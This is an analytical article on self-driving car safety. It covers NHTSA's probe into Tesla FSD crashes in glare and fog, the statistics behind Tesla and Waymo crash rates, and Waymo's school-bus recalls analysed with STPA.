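ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed steering motor or a software bug. But a car can also miss a pedestrian when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a low sun can wash out the image from a camera that meets its specification, and the network can process that image as designed. The Mars Polar Lander also failed without anything having broken.

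ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that come from the limits of a working system or from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then redesign the system or restrict its use. They also test for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

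Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) used a self-parking car as an example in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They traced the hazard of failing to detect a pedestrian back to rain, fog, lighting, sun angle and speed, then divided each condition into measurable classes. The worst class of fog was visibility below 60 metres.

Next they used simulated drives to learn what the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) should be. The learned rules need checking by hand because they can conflict. With the sun above a certain angle, one rule excluded speeds over about 44 km/h, while another allowed speeds over about 57 km/h if rain was light.

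Tesla has publicly described almost no limits of this kind. It has written that FSD (Supervised) is not restricted to specific conditions, and Musk has claimed that it "can operate in all conditions". Without a weather limit, safety depends on the car detecting when its cameras can no longer see well enough to drive safely.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's cars can do this. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. An engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*).

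The opening filing, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. The filing concerns ordinary conditions that reduce visibility, namely glare, fog and airborne dust.

The suspected defect is in the "degradation detection system", a run-time monitor that Tesla introduced in 2021 when it began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone. The monitor is meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

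The fatal crash happened in Arizona in November 2023, when a Model Y with FSD engaged struck Johna Story, 71, at high speed. She had got out of a car to help direct traffic after an earlier collision in sun glare. Her family and Tesla settled their lawsuit in June 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026).

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to NHTSA's summary of Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

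Nine crashes are too few to estimate reliably how often the monitor fails, especially without the number of miles FSD has driven in poor visibility. The true number may also be higher, because Tesla described problems with its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. But the crashes are good evidence of a design weakness. The monitor relies on the same cameras as the driving network, so glare can make both fail at once.

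### How much warning a driver needs

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s²:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 30 × 2.5 + 900 ÷ 14 ≈ 139 m

If the warning comes one second before impact, the obstacle is only 30 metres away, and the car reaches it before the driver touches the brake. The other rows of the table use the same assumptions.

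| Warning before impact | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | 30 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 75 m | 30 m/s |
| 3 s | 90 m | 26 m/s |
| 4 s | 120 m | 16 m/s |
| 4.7 s | 141 m | Stops just in time |

Even if the car itself braked without delay at the one-second mark, it would hit the obstacle at about 22 m/s. A driver can also take longer than 2.5 seconds to react. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, points out in the critique *New Tesla FSD safety data* that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. With a five-second reaction, the stopping distance grows to 214 metres.

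Even a driver who is watching the road can need an alert, because drivers do not know what the cameras see. Tesla could reply that anyone watching the road can see fog, but a driver who lowers the sun visor and sees the road clearly has no reason to suspect that the software cannot. In its letter, NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware of the conditions that impaired FSD, or of their own responsibility to intervene.

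In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent message annoys drivers less, and drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often, but a driver looking away from the screen can miss a message that makes no sound. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the changes and provide any tests of their effect on safety.

Slowing the car early is more dependable than warning the driver late. If visibility is 60 metres, a driver with the same reaction time can stop within that distance from about 16 m/s (59 km/h). *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article, reports that the version 15 update in November 2026 adjusted FSD's speed control for bad weather. The change is sensible, but the article supports it only with an owner's favourable account of driving in fog.

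### The case for cameras alone

Musk's main argument against extra sensors is that radar and cameras can give conflicting data. The car then has to decide which to use, and he considers that ambiguity more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. 试驾备忘录 reports that Tesla developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, then dropped it because the company thought it added more noise than useful information.

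A small calculation shows why this argument has some force. Suppose that in glare the cameras miss 1 obstacle in 100 and the radar misses 1 in 10, independently of each other. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects something misses only 1 in 1,000. But if the cameras cause one false alarm every 10,000 km and the radar causes five, the car may now brake for no reason six times in that distance. On a busy motorway, unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. (All these rates are invented.)

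The car does not have to brake hard every time the radar and cameras disagree. If the radar detects a vehicle that the cameras do not, the cameras may have degraded, and the car can slow gently and alert the driver while there is still time. A monitor that uses only the cameras cannot make this comparison. Having eight cameras does not solve the problem, because fog affects them all and low sun can blind every camera that faces it.

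Tesla has also tried to improve the cameras. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature and how Tesla tested it. Better processing of the camera signal could plausibly help with glare, but it can do less in dense fog, which scatters most of the light from a distant obstacle before it reaches the lens.

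Tesla's engineers reportedly warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He later conceded in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar existed, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarises reporting by Electrek. Tesla had given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency called it particularly relevant and asked for all related tests and correspondence by 12 August 2026.

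NHTSA also asked for any comparisons of FSD's performance in poor visibility before and after the change to cameras alone, and those results would be much more informative than a striking title alone. Older car radars often had difficulty with pedestrians and stationary objects, so the radar that Tesla removed might not have prevented the death in Arizona. Modern imaging radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, are better at this. Lidar has become cheap enough for Chinese carmakers to fit it to inexpensive models.

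### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's broader defence is that cars using FSD crash less. In February 2026 it claimed that these cars drove 5.3 million miles in North America per major collision, or "7X" fewer collisions (Shaikh, 2026, *Tesla Reveals Supervised FSD Has Driven Over 8.2 Billion Miles*). The other distances in the table are also Tesla's, from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

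| Cars | Miles per major collision | FSD's distance compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million | |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without them | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| US average, as Tesla calculates it | 660,000 | 8 times |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack. The first comparison therefore comes closest to isolating the effect of FSD, and it shows a much smaller benefit than the headline figure. Koopman made the same comparison with Tesla's November 2025 figures and got a ratio of about 1.8.

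Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter from two US senators that draws on a Reuters investigation and makes further criticisms. Tesla counts its own collisions mainly by airbag deployments, but the US average it compares them with includes any crash in which a vehicle had to be towed, which is a broader category. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A violent crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it.

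Tesla argues that the federal database it chose is the closest match available and that its estimate could be too high or too low. It considers the comparison within its own fleet the most valid. That comparison addresses the objection about towed vehicles, but not those about the five-second window or lost data.

Tesla was more careful in its evidence for Europe, which covers nearly 2 billion miles that cars with the newer hardware drove using FSD in 2025 and compares driving on the same types of road. Road type matters because 63 percent of FSD's miles were on highways, against 46 percent for manual driving with active safety features. FSD still had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, lighting or traffic, and that the results do not prove that FSD caused the difference.

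An invented example shows how much weather could matter. Suppose every car, with or without FSD, has 0.3 collisions per million miles in clear weather and 1.5 in poor visibility. If people drive 10 percent of their manual miles in poor visibility but only 2 percent of their FSD miles, the rates are

manual: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.42

FSD: 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.324

Under these assumptions, FSD would appear 23 percent safer although it makes no difference to safety. Even if nobody used FSD in poor visibility, it would appear only 29 percent safer, so weather alone would not explain Tesla's results, though several such effects together might.

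Other figures are less informative. Tesla's European test fleet drove 793,000 miles without a collision that the company attributed to FSD. By the calculation used for the distillation column, that is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with collisions as often as once every 264,000 miles. EVWire reports that Tesla has since added data from about 70,000 European customers. According to Anderson's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*, Tesla reported 207 crashes involving its driver assistance systems in May 2026, its highest monthly total. But use of FSD was growing quickly, so a record count does not imply a rising crash rate.

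All the figures for customers' cars describe the software and a driver together. Suppose that once every 100,000 miles the software makes an error that would cause a major collision, and that drivers correct 98 percent of these errors. The cars would then have one major collision every 5 million miles, which is close to Tesla's figure. Without drivers, they would have one every 100,000 miles. Tesla stresses in its submission that FSD's safety depends partly on the driver's ability to take over, which is a good reason not to apply the figures to a Cybercab.

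### When nobody is in the driver's seat

Tesla's robotaxis have driven much less. They had 14 reported crashes in roughly their first eight months. Fortune (2026) estimates that they drove about 800,000 miles in that time, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. It compares this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average driver.

Chance alone would not explain a fourfold gap, since 14 crashes are compatible with a true rate between one in 34,000 miles and one in 104,000. Different definitions might explain part of it, because robotaxi operators must report some contacts that the human figure may leave out. The early cars also carried safety monitors, so even this record does not measure the software alone. Tesla's rival Waymo has published crash rates based on far more driverless miles. More evidence on Tesla is accumulating, but Waymo still drove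 seven times as far each week in October 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

Remote help cannot replace the driver's ability to correct errors. Tesla's staff move stuck Cybercabs remotely, but this would be too slow to correct a steering error at motorway speed. Tesla planned to sell a few Cybercabs in December 2026, although it had not finished the software that would let owners recover a stuck car, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

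NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Cybercab on the day its service began. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, without prior government approval. DaSilva (2026) reports in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that Tesla maintains the rules on manual controls do not apply to the Cybercab. A rule about brake pedals is hard to apply to a car without them, but passengers still need protection if the software fails to brake. NHTSA is examining the data behind the certification and how far it relied on treating standards as inapplicable. In its opening filing, which covers about 1,000 vehicles, NHTSA alleges no crash and reaches no conclusion.

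In a separate inquiry, NHTSA began reviewing a petition on 9 October 2026 alleging that the Model Y robotaxi and the Cybercab exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries, and the petitioner supplied three videos. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

If the allegation is true, the software may have learned the behavior from people, who often drive a little over the limit. Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD (Supervised) exceed the detected limit in some cases to keep up with traffic. It reports that in 98 percent of a sample of such cases, the car was no faster than the median vehicle around it. Matching the traffic can be reasonable on a motorway, but outside a school the other drivers may be speeding too. A car needs more than twice the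 distance to brake from 30 mph as it does from 20.

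## Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has a much longer driverless record than Tesla. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with fewer in Austin and Atlanta. Remote staff can give a car information when it encounters something unusual, but nobody sits ready to correct its steering, so the record comes close to measuring the software alone.

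| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

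### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash reports and states' estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little.

NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the researchers divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Without this correction, the benchmark for any injury would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower than the benchmark instead of 82 percent. The researchers don't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

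The last step adjusts the human benchmark to match the streets Waymo uses. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles in the suburbs and 5 in the city centre, and do 20 percent of their driving in the centre. Their average is 1.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving in the centre should be compared with 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

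Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts as two in the benchmark, because each driver had a crash. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the lower number makes Waymo look worse than it is.

### Three serious crashes instead of 57

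At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 57 serious-injury crashes over the same distance (0.21 × 271.3). Waymo's percentages for each city imply that it had three.

| Area | Million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 |

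Three crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8 at 95 percent confidence. Dividing these bounds by 57 gives a rate between 1 and 15 percent of the human one, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. Chance cannot plausibly explain the whole gap, because if the true average were 57, the probability of three or fewer crashes would be less than one in a billion billion.

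The evidence from individual cities is much weaker. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of having none there.

### Checks on the comparison

Waymo's methods have been peer-reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied them to the first 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less common than among human drivers, with an interval from 87 to 99 percent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, so a check by outsiders is valuable.

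The best comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read every operator's crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They included the "maybe" cases, which raises Waymo's count. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (interval 60 to 75 percent).

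The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. Part of the reason may be that Teoh and colleagues used human drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmark in Phoenix almost exactly matches their injury rate of 1.33 per million miles. In San Francisco, their rate is 1.27 and Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6. If Waymo used their San Francisco rate, corrected in the same way, its injury rate there would be 64 percent lower than the human one, not the published 90 percent. Waymo still does better, but the size of its advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on which streets are used for the comparison.

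Another complication is that nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared driverless cars from all operators with human-driven ones and attributed about 42 percent of the gap in how often a crash injured someone to occupancy. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag point is a good answer, because the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

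The IIHS numbers can be used to correct roughly for the crashes in which the Waymo was empty. Fifteen of the 33 occupied Waymos were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 empty ones. If the empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, the total number of Waymos in such crashes would have been 29 instead of 21. Raising Waymo's current injury rate by the same proportion gives 0.93 per million miles, still 75 percent below the benchmark.

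Most of the remaining crashes seem to begin with other drivers. Jang found that in rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Sudden braking by the driverless cars could produce the same pattern, though Jang saw no sign of it in their movements at impact. Rear-end crashes are also where Waymo has improved least on human drivers. It had 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, compared with 169 at the benchmark rate, and these made up almost half of all its injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

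Waymo also has a better record than human drivers on insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so better brakes and newer safety features explain little of Waymo's advantage. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so this evidence is not fully independent either.

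### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare that even this mileage is barely enough to compare death rates. By the rule of three, a record of no events in n miles is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Atlanta's record of no events in 8.6 million miles is weak evidence of safety, because it is compatible with a rate as high as 0.35 per million miles, well above the human benchmark of 0.22 there.

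Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need

n = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Waymo has now covered almost exactly this distance with a much larger fleet, but not without a death.

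Each death raises the distance needed, by the same calculation, to about 435 million miles after one death and about 580 million after two. To measure the death rate to within 20 percent, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the human rate would need to record 96 deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles. At Waymo's recent pace of about 200 million miles a year, that would take more than 40 years.

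Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024, but at least two occurred in 2025. In January, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car then struck and killed the motorcyclist (Boing Boing, 2025). Neither report suggests that the Waymo's driving caused the death, but a count of fatal crashes regardless of fault would include both.

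The IIHS data provide a better comparison for such a count than the national death rate, which measures people killed rather than vehicles involved and includes freeways. Human drivers in Waymo's areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have about six over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would have a 6 percent chance of two or fewer, so its record is encouraging but narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths, and it does not publish a separate rate for them.

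### New software, new cities and new roads

Waymo pools all its driverless miles, although it has changed the software many times. The company says recent versions account for most of the total because the fleet is growing fast. Waymo had counted 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so 37 percent of the current total comes from the first half of 2026. It also says that splitting the record by version would leave too few miles for firm conclusions.

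Waymo's crash record gives little warning about a bad update. The fleet drives roughly 4 million miles a week. A new release as dangerous as an average human driver, with 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, would have about a 43 percent chance of getting through its first week without one. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes 3 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles without a serious crash, or three and a half weeks. Confirming that the release is as good as Waymo's average would take about 300 million miles, more than the fleet has ever driven. Minor crashes can reveal a problem sooner, but only if the new fault causes those as well.

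The statistics also depend on the assumption that crashes are independent. A software fault shared by the cars could cause several crashes in a few days, or a type of crash that had never happened before. The robotaxi company Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A low average crash rate would not have ruled out that event.

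Waymo also chooses where it drives. The local benchmark corrects for San Francisco being harder to drive in than Phoenix, but it does not show how the cars will handle a place unlike either. For example, the cities in the data get almost no snow. Waymo argues that good results so far increase confidence in the process it uses to approve new areas, but Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations or other companies.

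Freeway driving needs separate evidence because its risks are different. A car at 65 mph has nearly five times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and stopping in a lane is much more dangerous on a freeway. Waymo excludes freeways from the benchmark and says it will publish a comparison when it has enough freeway miles.

Waymo's count excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data also omit vehicles that nothing hit. This makes the comparison fair, but it means that if a cyclist swerves around a badly stopped Waymo and falls, the injury is not counted. The company points out that it does count collisions with its stopped cars. The count also excludes illegal or obstructive driving that doesn't lead to a crash, although such behaviour has contributed to Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods and freeway work zones. Harm to animals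 is left out too. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes the outcry in San Francisco when a Waymo killed Kitkat, a popular neighbourhood cat.

More traffic could offset some of the benefit. At Waymo's injury rate, its cars could drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But robotaxi trips that replace walks or bus rides add crashes, as do empty drives to pick up passengers.

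US operators must report crashes but not mileage, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a crash rate unless a company volunteers its mileage, as Waymo does. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Waymo supports a standard reporting system that would include airbag deployments and an injury scale, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

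### Evidence before release

Crash rates become available too late to approve an update, so Waymo relies on other evidence first. Its engineers test each release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation, and the company sets out the results in a safety case. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, similarly recommended using crash rates alongside other methods, as one indicator that can build confidence gradually.

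Simulation is the most important of these methods. Engineers reconstruct a real crash or near miss from the paths of everyone involved, replace one vehicle with one driven by the Waymo software, and rerun the scene. They can also simulate what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) added such simulated collisions to the real ones from 6.1 million miles of supervised driving.

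In one study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put the company's software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. In the first role, it avoided many of the crashes just by never driving drunk or jumping a red light. The second role is a better test of its reactions, though the result still depends on how realistically the simulator models the sensors and the other driver.

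Some collisions are unavoidable, so a simulated collision does not show that the software drove badly. Waymo therefore runs the same scene with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is looking at the hazard, which it calls NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). *Waymo pitted its autonomous vehicles against a virtual superhuman driver* describes this driver as a person whose eyes are always on the road. The standard is stricter than the crash benchmark, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider both standards legitimate, and stress that beating the average driver does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo cannot calculate a real crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

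### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off, and Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

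Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

Waymo's two impact speeds can be reproduced by assuming that the child came into view 8.9 metres ahead, that both drivers would brake at 7 m/s², and that Waymo's car began braking after 0.7 seconds, while the human would have begun after 1 second. These distances and times were chosen to fit Waymo's figures, not measured. The same assumptions can be used to calculate the result for a slower approach.

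| Approach speed | Impact speed, Waymo | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 8 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The Waymo's 0.3-second advantage in reaction time is valuable, but driving 4 mph slower would have helped the human driver more than matching it. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars might have slowed down before anyone ran out. Waymo's comparison does not account for this if the model starts at the Waymo's speed, as the phrase "same situation" implies.

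NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating separately. NHTSA is asking whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. It expects to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

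## Robotaxi recalls over school buses, floods and freeway work zones

In the months before the Santa Monica crash, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign at these stops. On an undivided road, drivers in both directions must then wait, because a child may be about to cross. The cars hit nobody, so these incidents do not affect Waymo's low crash rate.

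Waymo issued a recall over school buses in December 2025 and two more in 2026, over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so these recalls meant new software or new limits on where the cars could drive, without a trip to a garage.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the regulator. The software already had features to keep the cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The trouble began with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, an encounter could go like this:

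1. The car detects a school bus with its red lights flashing, and slows or stops.
2. The software calculates, using the new predictions, that the car may be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. It ranks getting out of the way above staying put.
4. The car drives past the bus while the stop arm is still out.

Nothing had broken, and each priority makes sense on its own. The older software probably ranked them wrongly too, but this did no harm as long as the predictions seldom triggered it. A test of the new prediction method alone could have missed the problem, and might even have shown an improvement.

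Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past a school bus's stop arm. The fix, which stops the software from ranking the two priorities this way, reached the last of the 3,067 affected systems on 17 November.

At least one incident had a different cause. In Atlanta, a Waymo drove around the front of a bus while children were getting off. The company said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* Changing the order of priorities does not help if the car has not detected the signals.

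### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, suits failures like this because it does not assume that a part has to break for a failure to occur. In the four steps Thomas (2020) sets out, analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure (who commands what, and what feedback they get), list the unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause each one.

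An unsafe control action is a command that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, which are meant to brake on landing but are unsafe if they do so during a normal take-off. They distinguish four ways a command can be unsafe, and the table applies these to "proceed" for a car that has met a school bus. The entries are illustrative and do not come from Waymo.

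| Type | What the car does | Context that makes it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Command not given | Stays where it is | It is standing on a railway crossing |
| Command given | Drives past the bus | The stop arm is out |
| Wrong time or order | Sets off as the arm folds in | A child is still in the road |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Starts to pass, then halts beside the bus | It hides children from other drivers |

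Driving around a stopped vehicle is often correct, but if the vehicle is a school bus with its stop arm out, it is illegal and could kill a child. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that they would now cross a double line to get past a stopped delivery truck.

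Analysts therefore write the context into each entry. Thomas (2023) gives the example "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving". For Waymo, the entry would be "Driving software provides 'proceed' while the bus has its stop arm out". Inverting this entry gives the requirement that the software must not provide "proceed" while the stop arm is out, whatever the reason.

Engineers then have to look for every reason the car might pass the bus, and the false calculation about blocking the bus is only one. The car may fail to detect the signals, as in Atlanta, or it may classify the bus as an ordinary truck. It can also pass the bus even when the controller gives the right command, if the brakes do not hold it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists such failures of execution as a separate category of scenario.

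STPA starts from the command and its effect, so unlike HAZOP, it does not need a design intent to compare the command with. Analysts still have to think of the contexts, and STPA does not estimate how often each will occur. *RL-STPA* (2026) adds that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but must be reinterpreted for trained policies.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

Two months after the fix, a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. This account follows the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

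At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. Another car followed it, and nobody was hurt.

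The car behaved correctly until it received the answer. SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice, so by that definition the worker was not driving, but in practice the "No" worked as permission to go. An STPA diagram that showed the answer only as feedback would still lead analysts to the problem, because they later examine what happens when feedback is wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much weight such an answer deserves. Suppose remote workers get this question wrong 2 percent of the time, and the car's own sensors indicate a 95 percent chance that the signals are active. After a "No", the chance that they are active is

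0.95 × 0.02 ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28 percent

If the sensors had indicated only 50 percent, the result would be 2 percent. These inputs are invented. Even 2 percent is a lot when a child may be crossing and the alternative is to wait about a minute. A safer rule would keep the car still until the arm folds in or the bus drives away, and use remote staff only for unusual cases, such as a parked bus with a jammed arm.

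### Did the fix work?

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could check Waymo's repair independently. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

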